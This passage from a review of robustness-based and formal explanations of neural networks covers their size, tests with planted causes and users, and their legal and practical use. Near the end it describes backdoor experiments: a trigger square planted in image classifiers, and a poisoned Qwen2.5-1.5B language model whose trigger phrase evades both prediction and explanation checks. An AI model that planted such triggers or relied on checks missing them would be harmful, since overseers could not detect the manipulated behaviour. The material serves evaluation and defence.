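| VeriX | MNIST, small network | Any change up to 0.05 | 23% |
| FAME | Traffic signs, small network | Any change up to 0.01 | 31% |
| FAME | CIFAR-10, small ResNet | Any change up to 0.008 | 54% or 76% |
| FaVeX | MNIST, 25,000 neurons | Any change up to 0.25 | 32% |
| FaVeX | MNIST, 230,000 neurons | Any change up to 0.25 | 58% |
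| FaVeX | CIFAR-10, 230,000 neurons | Any change up to 0.063 | 72% |
| Carter and colleagues | CIFAR-10, three networks | Replaced with the average | Under 5% |
| Carter and colleagues | ImageNet, Inception v3 | Masked | 9% |
| Kelly and colleagues | ImageNet, 15 networks | Set to zero | 5% to 25% |
| *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations* | ImageNet and two other datasets, three networks | Replaced with a baseline value | 4% |

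The proved sets are larger partly because they have to withstand every change within the radius, while the others have to work against only one background. Loose bounds and unfinished proofs also enlarge some of the proved sets. An explanation that covers 72% of a picture is of little use to a person, and De Palma and colleagues call one of the ordinary MNIST explanations "too large to be meaningful". The small sets are easier to look at, but they aren't guaranteed to work against other backgrounds.

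The size of a set isn't a reliable sign of a wrong answer either. Carter and colleagues found smaller sets for misclassified CIFAR-10 images than for correctly classified ones. On ImageNet, Kelly and colleagues found larger sets for misclassified images, covering about 2.6% more of the image. Carter and colleagues' stopping rule required a fixed level of confidence, whereas Kelly and colleagues' rule required only the same top class.

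A decision may also have an enormous number of minimal sets. Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" when at least 10 of its 20 yes-or-no inputs are "yes", and in the case being explained all 20 are. Any 10 of them form a minimal sufficient set, so there are 184,756 equally valid explanations. Durand notes that in the worst case the number grows exponentially with the number of features. Real photographs can also have several minimal sets. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) divides each photograph into regions and collects as many minimal sets as its search can find, blurring the rest of the image for each one.

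Showing only one of these sets can mislead. Carter and colleagues mention a cancer detector that relied on rulers, which dermatologists had placed beside moles they already found suspicious. Suppose the mole and the ruler are each sufficient for the network to predict cancer. An explanation containing only the mole would be correct, but a doctor might wrongly conclude from it that the ruler didn't matter.

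Testing the ruler directly would be more informative. A verifier could fix only the ruler's pixels and let the rest of the photograph vary within the radius. If the prediction can't change in this test, but can change when the ruler's pixels also vary, then fixing the ruler is enough to protect the diagnosis from changes of that size. Someone has to suspect the ruler first, because a search for a single minimal set may return one that doesn't include it.

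## Have the explanations been tested against known answers or with users?

Researchers can deliberately plant a clue like the rulers that the cancer detector learned to rely on by accident. For example, they can train a network to rely on a white square in the corner of an image, then check whether an explanation picks out the square. They can also give people explanations and measure whether they predict the network's outputs better, or catch more of its mistakes, than people without explanations. Neither test depends on a score that an explanation method was designed to optimise.

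Robustness-based explanations have had little testing against known answers or with users. Hsieh and colleagues ran a basic sanity check on Greedy-AS and compared its choices with people's on 30 short texts. Fel and colleagues describe some of EVA's explanations of handwritten digits as "easily understandable by humans", but their experiments rely on automatic scores. The larger tests were of other explanation methods, although a few included methods closely related to sufficient sets.

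### Scrambling the network's weights

An explanation of a network should change when the network does. A method that only traced the outlines of objects would produce the same convincing picture for any network, trained or not. To rule this out, Hsieh and colleagues replaced the weights of a network's last layer with random ones, explained the same inputs again, and computed the rank correlation between the old and new rankings. This correlation is 1 if the order is the same and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

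The correlation was 0.18 for Greedy-AS, 0.30 for both the plain gradient and integrated gradients, and 0.49 for blanking one feature at a time. SHAP had the lowest correlation, 0.11. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that Greedy-AS passes the test.

Greedy-AS passes this check, but the check is easy to pass. The original version scrambles the network layer by layer, whereas this one scrambled only the last layer. A low correlation can also come from noise, because Greedy-AS estimates its ranking from a random sample of subsets and two runs on the same network won't agree perfectly. If two runs correlated at only 0.3, say, a fall to 0.18 would mean very little, and Hsieh and colleagues don't report the correlation between runs. A method that ranked pixels at random would do best. The check can expose a method that ignores the network, but it can't show that a method has found what the network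 uses.

### Planting the answer

In *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, He, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested explanations against planted causes because they distrusted the standard tests. In one example, a network that detects security flaws classified a piece of code as vulnerable with full confidence. Removing the 20% of the code that integrated gradients ranked highest lowered the network's confidence by 72 percentage points, but removing a random 20% lowered it by 88. They call this "random dominance", and it also affected their tests on photographs. The removal test separated good methods from bad ones on MNIST, but random selection beat most of the methods on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

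The likely reason is that removing features produces inputs unlike anything the network has seen. A program for detecting unusual images flagged 10% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, 64% of those with the top pixels removed, and nearly all of those showing only the top pixels on a black background. The Deletion and Insertion tests have the same weakness. But a random order doesn't always score best. In the ImageNet experiments by Hsieh and colleagues, Greedy-AS and most other methods beat it on Deletion.

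He et al. propose three "trend tests" instead. Two of them use a backdoor, a small pattern that makes the network give an answer chosen by whoever planted it. For CIFAR-10, they put a white 4 × 4 pixel square in the corner of 5% of the training images and gave those images the wrong label.

- **Evolving model with a backdoor:** They save copies of the network as it learns the backdoor. As the probability of the planted answer rises, the explanation's top pixels should cover more of the square.
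- **Partial trigger:** They reveal between 10% and 100% of the square to a network that has already learned it. Again, the explanation's coverage should rise with the probability of the planted answer.
- **Evolving model:** This test has no backdoor. Explanations should change most at the stages of training when the network's error changes most.

The score in each test is the correlation between the two trends. The best methods on CIFAR-10 were integrated gradients (average correlation 0.62), a variant of it that averages over noisy copies of the image (0.71), and sliding a patch over the image (0.71). LIME and a version of SHAP did worst on Tiny ImageNet. None of the ten methods in the main comparison was robustness-based. He and colleagues also tried Anchors, whose explanations were stable on CIFAR-10 but did relatively badly on the trend tests. This suggests that stability may not be a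 reliable sign of quality, but it doesn't show how a set proved to be sufficient would do, since Anchors' sets are rarely sufficient in the worst case.

The trend tests also have weaknesses. Correlation ignores the overall level, so an explanation whose coverage of the square rose from 2% to 10% would score as well as one whose coverage rose from 20% to 100%. The square's colour may matter too. The three best methods all compare the image with a replacement or baseline value, and a black value would favour a white square. Repeating the tests with a black square would show how much of these methods' lead comes from its colour, and would be fairer to robustness-based methods, which don't use a baseline.

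### A planted cause may not be the only one

He and colleagues also trained a network on images of aeroplanes pasted onto coasts and cats pasted into bedrooms. The network could use either the object or the background to tell the two classes apart, so they tested it on objects alone, on backgrounds alone, and on swapped pairs, where they counted the label that goes with the background as correct.

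| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Aeroplanes on coasts, cats in bedrooms | 96.65% |
| Backgrounds alone | 90.10% |
| Objects alone | 58.45% |
| Cats on coasts, aeroplanes in bedrooms | 64.55% |

The researchers concluded that the background mattered more, so they used it as the correct answer when scoring explanations. The noise-averaging variant of integrated gradients matched it well, with a similarity score of 0.81 out of 1. Ordinary integrated gradients, which had marked both the sky and the aeroplane, scored 0.25.

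But the last row suggests that the network relied only partly on the sky. When object and background disagreed, the network followed the background in 65% of images and the object in the other 35%. An explanation that marks both may therefore be more accurate than its score indicates. Planting a cause ensures that the network can use it, but researchers still have to measure how much it does.

Even a correct robustness-based method can also fail this kind of test if the radius is too small for changes to the planted cause to affect the answer. Suppose a network answers "aeroplane" whenever one corner pixel is brighter than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and otherwise classifies the picture normally. We show it a cat with the corner pixel at 1. At a radius of 0.1, the pixel can't fall below 0.9, so no permitted change affects the answer. The minimal sufficient set is therefore empty, and the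 method fails the test. At a radius of 0.6, the pixel can fall below 0.5, so the only minimal sufficient set is the corner pixel, and the method passes.

An attack using projected gradient descent could fail here at any radius, because the network's output stays flat until the pixel drops to 0.5, leaving no slope to follow. Real networks don't switch this sharply, but their response to a strong cue can level off similarly. A planted-cause test of Greedy-AS or a formal explanation should therefore cover several radii, including some large enough to erase the planted cue.

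Computing time would not prevent a trend test on small networks. Five to ten saved copies of a network are enough for the test, according to He and colleagues. At FAME's speed on its small traffic-sign network, explaining one image for every copy would take about a minute. Doing the same with Greedy-AS for an ImageNet photograph would take 11 to 23 minutes at the speed Hsieh and colleagues report.

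### Thirty texts and thirty readers

For their user study, Hsieh and colleagues recruited a convenience sample of 30 people with a background in computer science. Each person saw some of the 30 texts with their true categories, such as "sport", and marked the five to seven words most relevant to the category. Ten people marked each text, and the words marked most often became the reference answer. The researchers then counted how many of each method's top five words were in that answer.

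| Method | Top word in the reference answer | Average precision over the top one to five words |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 83% | 0.76 |
| Expected gradients | 90% | 0.73 |
| Plain gradient | 83% | 0.71 |
| SHAP | 73% | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 83% | 0.61 |
| Anchors | 93% | – |
| Random order | 17% | 0.25 |

Greedy-AS has the best average, but its lead over expected gradients is small given a sample of only 30 texts. When only the top word is counted, it trails Anchors by three texts. Still, the result is evidence against the concern that an attack will mostly select meaningless words, at least for this classifier.

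The comparison with readers' markings is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful, because the readers never saw an explanation or tried to predict the classifier's answers. They marked the words that would justify the true category, whereas the explanations were meant to show why the classifier chose its answer, and this classifier was wrong on 29% of its test data. If it recognised sport questions by some irrelevant word, a faithful explanation would include that word and score lower. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that treating the scores as a measure of fidelity assumes users can pick out the words responsible for the prediction. The comparison of DD-CAM's maps with radiologists' markings depends on a similar assumption.

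*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, 2022) separates three things a person might understand: where the right answer to the task changes, where the model's answer changes, and where the model is wrong. Without some assumption about what people already believe, explanations can improve only people's understanding of the model's answers. For example, an explanation may reveal that a lender's model relies on postcodes, but to recognise this as a mistake, a person needs some prior idea of what should matter. People therefore need their intuitions to use an explanation, even though agreement with those intuitions is a poor test of whether the explanation is true.

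### Does an explanation help people predict the model?

A better test is to ask people to predict what the model will do, because their predictions can be checked against its output. Such tests are rare. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) covers about 18,000 papers from the previous decade. Its filters found 253 that made claims about human understanding, and 128 of those had tested the claims on people. Thirteen of the 128 didn't report how many people took part.

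Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran 39 user tests with five kinds of explanation, on text and on tables. Participants needed a technical background and had to pass a screening test. LIME improved their predictions of the model's answers on tables by 11 percentage points, plus or minus about 9. On text the improvement was 1 point, which could easily be chance. No other method clearly helped people predict the model's answers to new inputs.

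Anchors was among the five. According to *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), people reached 75.8% accuracy with Anchors and 81.9% with LIME, though the margins of error overlap widely. The same paper also replaced the people with a small machine-learning model, trained to predict the original model's answer from each input and its explanation. With 1,000 training examples, it reached 93.7% with Anchors and 100% with LIME, the same ranking as with people. A simulation like this needs no human participants and could show whether a robustness-based explanation contains enough information to be useful, but not whether people would be able to use it.

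People may also do better or worse just because they were shown something that looks like an explanation. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) controlled for this with placebo explanations in a large experiment. Real attributions helped only marginally, and people sometimes made worse decisions with them.

The largest experiment on image explanations is probably *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), with 1,150 participants. It tested six attribution methods in three situations: detecting a bias in a classifier, working out how a classifier solves a task too hard for a layperson, and understanding a classifier's failures on ImageNet. The methods' usefulness varied widely between situations, and on ImageNet they didn't help. Standard faithfulness scores didn't predict which methods would be useful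 to people. None of the six methods was robustness-based, but the finding about faithfulness scores matters for EVA and Greedy-AS because the evidence for them on ImageNet relies on such scores.

The form of an explanation may matter as much as its accuracy. *CoAX* (2026) compares explanations that show only how important each column is with explanations that also show whether the column counted for or against the prediction. Each participant predicts the model's answer first without the explanation and then with it, so the comparison doesn't depend on differences between people. Greedy-AS and formal explanations are of the first type, so they can identify debt as important without showing whether higher debt helps or hurts. If people turn out to need the direction, both would have to show it, perhaps by displaying the counterexample that an attack or verifier has already found.

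### Sufficient regions shown to students

The most encouraging result from tests with people concerns sets that resemble sufficient sets. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) divided ImageNet photographs into 49 patches and searched for minimal groups of patches that kept a VGG network confident when the rest of the image was blank. For 80% of photographs, ten patches or fewer were enough. On average, the search found nearly two groups per photograph with no patch in common, and between four and five if groups could share one patch. The method displays up to three groups as a graph. Below each group, it shows versions with one patch removed and the network's confidence in each.

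Sixty engineering students, in three groups, used either this graph or one of two kinds of heat map. For each of ten photographs, they saw two partly hidden versions and chose the one that the network would more confidently assign to the original class. Students with the graph averaged 8.6 correct answers, while those with heat maps averaged 5.4 and 5.3. Guessing would average five. The graph users were also more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, while the heat map users were about equally confident either way.

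The size of the effect is partly due to the choice of questions. The graph shows how confident the network is when parts of the photograph are hidden, and the questions were about hiding other parts of the same photograph. Students could also click on an option to highlight the parts of the graph that overlapped with it, and heat maps have no comparable feature. The results might have been different if the questions had been about new photographs.

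In a follow-up with 40 more students, those who saw only the minimal groups, without the graph below them, scored significantly lower than those who had the full version. This is a concern for formal explanations, because a formal method's standard output is a single minimal set, which is less than even the reduced version showed. The sets in this experiment came from blanking patches, with no attack or proof, so the experiment didn't test whether a guarantee helps people.

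Five brief searches in December 2026 found no user study of formal explanations, though one may exist. The lack of a study isn't evidence that people would do badly with these explanations. The results for heat maps and Anchors can't be applied to formal explanations, because a proof supports a different kind of prediction.

A proof would also make the answers in such a study easier to mark. In the earlier loan example, when the free columns can take any permitted value, the explanation is income and debt. Anyone who understands it should know that the lender would still approve the same applicant at age 25, and the proof guarantees that this answer is right. A second question could ask whether another £2,000 of debt would lead to a refusal, to catch a likely misreading. The explanation doesn't settle this, because it means only that some change to debt could reverse the decision. The score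 would fall from 40 to 36, still above the cut-off of 30. People who answered "yes" would be treating a correct explanation as a warning that the approval was fragile.

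## What evidence would justify relying on one in a high-stakes decision?

A lender, a hospital, an aircraft manufacturer and a bias auditor could all compute formal explanations of their models, but each would need them to support a different claim. A proof of sufficiency shows only that no permitted change to the features outside the explanation alters the model's output. The further a user's claim goes beyond that, the more evidence it needs.

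### Telling an applicant why credit was refused

In the earlier loan example, the lender approves anyone whose income − 2 × debt + age ÷ 4 is above 30, with income and debt in thousands of pounds. An applicant aged 40 with an income of £30,000 and a debt of £10,000 scores 20, so the lender refuses the loan. If columns can take any realistic value and nobody over 75 applies, the only minimal sufficient set is income and debt. This explanation is correct, but the applicant can't tell from it whether they need to earn £1,000 more or £100,000 more. The smallest changes that flip the decision would be more useful. These are either raising income above £40,000 or reducing debt below £5,000.

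European case law also suggests that an explanation can describe such changes. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer in Austria a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" in such decisions. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, but it could be enough to tell people how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), repeats this point.

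A bare set of features doesn't meet that description, but the smallest changes that would flip the decision could, provided they are computed on the model that made it. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, Dun & Bradstreet had sent the customer information suggesting very good credit standing, while her actual profile classed her as not creditworthy. An explanation of a simplified copy of the model could mislead in the same way. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. Formal explanations suit this arrangement because an expert could rerun the verifier on the confidential model, and the customer would need to see only the result.

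The EU's AI Act adds a second right. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers certain high-risk uses, whether or not the decision is fully automated, and applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. A sufficient set might help to identify the main elements, but no analysis of a model can show whether an employee reviewed its output or just accepted it. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc predicts that Article 86 will have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR right.

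It is also unclear when people can start using Article 86. Credit scoring of individuals is a high-risk use, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the requirements for such uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Under the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, Article 86 has still applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that define which systems are high-risk are postponed, and without them the right may have no effect. The Act also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market by 2 December 2027, unless their design later changes significantly. A lender that kept an old credit model might therefore not be subject to Article 86 for years, though the GDPR would still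 apply.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, and its implementing rule, Regulation B, requires those reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) explained how this applies to complex algorithms in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) and issued another circular on this in 2023. It withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, last updated in April 2026, lists no replacement. Withdrawing guidance doesn't repeal the statute or the regulation, so lenders still owe applicants specific reasons. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, also requires notices from employers, landlords and insurers who act on a consumer report, according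 to the text of the 2023 circular in the Federal Register (2024).

A sufficient set can differ from the principal reasons. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender may identify the principal reasons by comparing the applicant, factor by factor, with people who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose those people have an average income of £42,000, an average debt of £10,000 and an average age of 40. The refused applicant falls short only on income, so income is the principal reason. The sufficient set also includes debt, although this applicant's debt is exactly average. A lender that copied the set into its refusal letter would be citing debt, which by this method didn't count against the applicant. The method needs a baseline, in this case the comparison group, and that is an advantage for identifying principal reasons.

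### Checking a diagnosis and certifying an aircraft

A hospital needs to know whether a diagnosis is right, but a proof of sufficiency concerns only the model's output. If a network mistakes a healthy lung for pneumonia, a verifier can still prove that some set of pixels is sufficient for the model to output "pneumonia". The set may still help a doctor who notices that it covers a label in the corner of the X-ray instead of the lung. Only a trial can show whether doctors do notice, and whether a plausible-looking set makes them trust wrong diagnoses more.

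Article 86 usually won't help the patient either, because most diagnostic devices aren't on the list of uses it covers. These devices fall under the AI Act's product rules, and Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* gives 2 August 2028 as the date by which medical devices must comply.

The AI Act affects aircraft indirectly. The text of the Digital Omnibus on EUR-Lex requires the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, is more specific. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, it asks manufacturers to define the conditions in which a system will operate, show that their data cover those conditions, and verify that the trained model performs well and remains stable across them. It separates the explanations that engineers and accident investigators need from those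 that a pilot needs in flight.

The manufacturer of a camera system that detects runways has to show that it works in rain, in low sun and with a dirty lens. Like fog, these conditions change pixels inside a sufficient set as well as outside it, so even a long list of formal explanations would not meet EASA's objectives. Tests and proofs about the whole image under those conditions would come closer.

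Sufficient sets could be more useful during development. If the sets for hundreds of images lay mostly on the grass beside the runway, engineers would have a reason to test the system at airports surrounded by sand. The aircraft industry is already interested, since Airbus employs two of the researchers who developed FAME. However, Boumazouza and colleagues tested FAME on standard benchmarks, not on images from aircraft.

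### Auditing for bias

An auditor can use a verifier to determine exactly whether changing an applicant's recorded ethnicity alone, with every other column fixed, would have changed the decision. For shallow tree models, this takes well under a second. An ordinary minimal set is less conclusive. If the set omits ethnicity, changing ethnicity alone can't change the decision, but if the set includes it, the decision may change only when other columns change too.

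But a model can pass this test for every applicant and still refuse one group twice as often as another, because postcodes or employment histories may stand in for ethnicity. To detect this, the auditor has to compare refusal rates and errors between groups, which requires data on ethnicity even if the model doesn't use it. The Digital Omnibus allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data when doing so is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias, and when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. A formal explanation can then help the auditor investigate individual cases, but it can't replace the comparison between groups.

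### Could a regulator certify the predictions instead?

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) argue in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* that it can never be enough for a regulator to certify that a model's predictions are reliable while ignoring explanations.

Their proof compares two models that differ in a single weight. Suppose a lender's table has a column for a promotional code, which is 0 for everyone in the test data. One model ignores the column, while the other adds 100 points to the score when the code is 1. Both models give every applicant in the test data the same score, so they tie on accuracy and on any other measure computed only from the test inputs, the correct answers and the models' outputs. Yet anyone who enters the code gets a loan from the second model. A check that measures how sensitive each model is to each column can detect the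 difference.

The theorem is correct but narrower than the paper's title suggests. It shows that such a pair of models can exist, but Shakhovska and colleagues don't claim that deployed models typically contain a hidden column like this. A second theorem extends the result to columns that vary slightly in the test data. Both theorems assume that the certifier sees only data like the test data. They conclude that under this restriction, nobody can certify a model against such failures through an interface that hides its weights. However, a tester who can choose the inputs can enter a 1 in the hidden column and see the score jump by 100. The certifier therefore needs inputs unlike the test data more than access to the weights.

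Attacks and verifiers provide such inputs, so it is odd that the paper counts certified robustness among the guarantees that can't distinguish the two models. A verifier covers every input in the permitted region, including those with the code set to 1 if the region is large enough. For the refused applicant who scored 20, every sufficient set for the second model would then have to include the code, while no minimal set for the first model would. The theorem therefore supports formal explanations more strongly than the paper suggests.

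The experiments give much weaker support for certifying explanations. In one, Shakhovska and colleagues trained a simple text classifier to predict which messages from Telegram war-reporting channels would be widely forwarded, and planted a rare cue in the training data. Adding the cue to other messages then misled the classifier 88% of the time, up from 28%, while its accuracy on validation data rose from 73% to 89%. Their explanation measure, which tracks how far the classifier's overall pattern of attributions has moved from a trusted reference, rose from 0.10 to 0.18. This was below their limit of 0.20, so the compromised classifier would still have passed. The measure also requires a reference from before the attack.

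Shakhovska and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model they adapted to the same task. Their prediction check measured conformal coverage, which is how often a set of answers designed to include the right one 90% of the time actually does. Coverage stayed between 88% and 90% however much of the data they poisoned, while the attack's success rate rose from 39% without poisoning to 99% when a fifth of one class contained the trigger phrase. The explanation check also missed the backdoor, because it used integrated gradients on clean texts that didn't contain the phrase. Even without poisoning, the explanations were unstable, with instability at or above the 0.20 limit for every amount of training data. The researchers call this a boundary case, and they ran the poisoning test only once at each level. The test confirms that a prediction check can miss a backdoor, but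 it doesn't show an explanation check catching one in a language model.

### Using a model that people can read

Cynthia Rudin's 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, argues that an explanation which only approximates a model must sometimes be wrong, and that one which matched it perfectly would make the original model unnecessary. When data comes in tables with meaningful columns, simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones. Rudin's best-known example is a short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offences, which predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used by American courts.

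Part of this criticism doesn't apply to formal explanations, because a proof is about the original model rather than an approximation of it. Another part still applies, because knowing which inputs a model uses doesn't reveal how it uses them. Telling a loan applicant that the decision depended on income and debt is much less informative than giving them the formula, which they could use to work out the effect of any change.

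Even readable models can need explaining. In *No Silver Bullet* (2023), Marques-Silva and Ignatiev show that the path an input takes through a decision tree may contain unnecessary tests. Suppose a tree approves anyone with an income above £40,000, and then approves the remaining applicants if their debt is below £5,000. For someone with a low income and little debt, the path is "income of £40,000 or less, and debt below £5,000", which wrongly suggests that the low income helped. Debt below £5,000 guarantees approval at any income, so the minimal sufficient set is debt alone. In experiments reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw a simple model's workings predicted its outputs better but were worse at noticing its large mistakes.

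The objection that simple models sacrifice accuracy is strongest for photographs, where a short formula over pixels can't compete with a neural network. For credit decisions, a lender should have to show that a complex model is meaningfully more accurate than a readable one. Formal explanations would still be useful for the readable model, and would be easiest to compute for it.

### What the evidence should include

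The proof has to cover the deployed model, including the steps that resize an image or round numbers before the network receives them. If a device runs a compressed version of the network, a proof about the original doesn't apply. In 2021, Jia and Rinard constructed images that broke a verifier's guarantee by exploiting only small rounding errors in the running network's arithmetic.

Next, someone has to measure how many realistic changes the proof covers. A hospital could scan the same patients on two machines and count how often the second image falls within the region proved for the first. At the radii used so far, the count would probably be zero. For tabular data, a lender could compare each column's radius with the errors and changes it finds in its own records.

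An independent team should then check the explanation with a different verifier. This takes far less computation than finding the explanation, because one query can confirm that the set of features is sufficient. If the first team supplies a counterexample for each feature in the set, the second team can check each counterexample with a single run of the network. Usefulness scores need replication even more, because one team ranked Greedy-AS first and another ranked it last on the same test.

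A proof of sufficiency covers every permitted change to one input, so it needs no sampling. It doesn't show how often the method will work on the next thousand patients, or how often it will reveal a misleading cue. Researchers have to estimate both rates by sampling. For the second, they can train copies of the model with planted shortcuts, confirm that the copies use them, and count how often the explanation leaves the shortcut out. They should also count false alarms in copies without a planted shortcut, because an explanation that included nearly every feature would rarely miss one.

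If a method has no failures in n independent cases, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is the rate p at which n successes in a row would have only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Cases with no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The tests of FaVeX on its largest network used three images per dataset, and many other studies used 100. Even a perfect result on 100 images is compatible with a failure rate of one in 34. Showing that the rate is at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases if none fail and about 4,700 if one does. The cases also have to be independent and typical of actual use. Three thousand video frames from one landing are closer to one case than to 3,000, and X-rays from one hospital provide little evidence about another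 hospital's scanner.

The last requirement is a controlled trial that measures how explanations affect decisions. For a diagnostic tool, researchers could randomly assign doctors to three groups. The first would see only the model's diagnosis. The second would also see a proved sufficient set, and the third would instead see a placebo, an equally plausible but unproved region of the same size. The main result should be the share of correct final decisions, reported separately for cases where the model was right and where it was wrong.

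Such a trial needs more cases than most explanation studies have used. Suppose doctors without an explanation catch 60% of the model's mistakes. Researchers would need about 350 decisions per group, on cases where the model is wrong, to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 70% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting an increase to 65% would take almost 1,500. If each doctor judges 20 of these cases, and decisions by the same doctor are slightly correlated (0.05), detecting the increase to 70% takes about 690 decisions by 35 doctors in each group. A model that is wrong 5% of the time would make that many mistakes in 13,800 ordinary cases, so researchers would have to select extra mistakes for the trial. Doctors who see so many mistakes may become more suspicious of the model than they would be in practice.

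A trial for credit explanations would be easier. Researchers could show refused applicants either the sufficient set or the smallest changes that flip the decision, then ask which of several changes would have led to approval. They could check every answer by running the lender's model.
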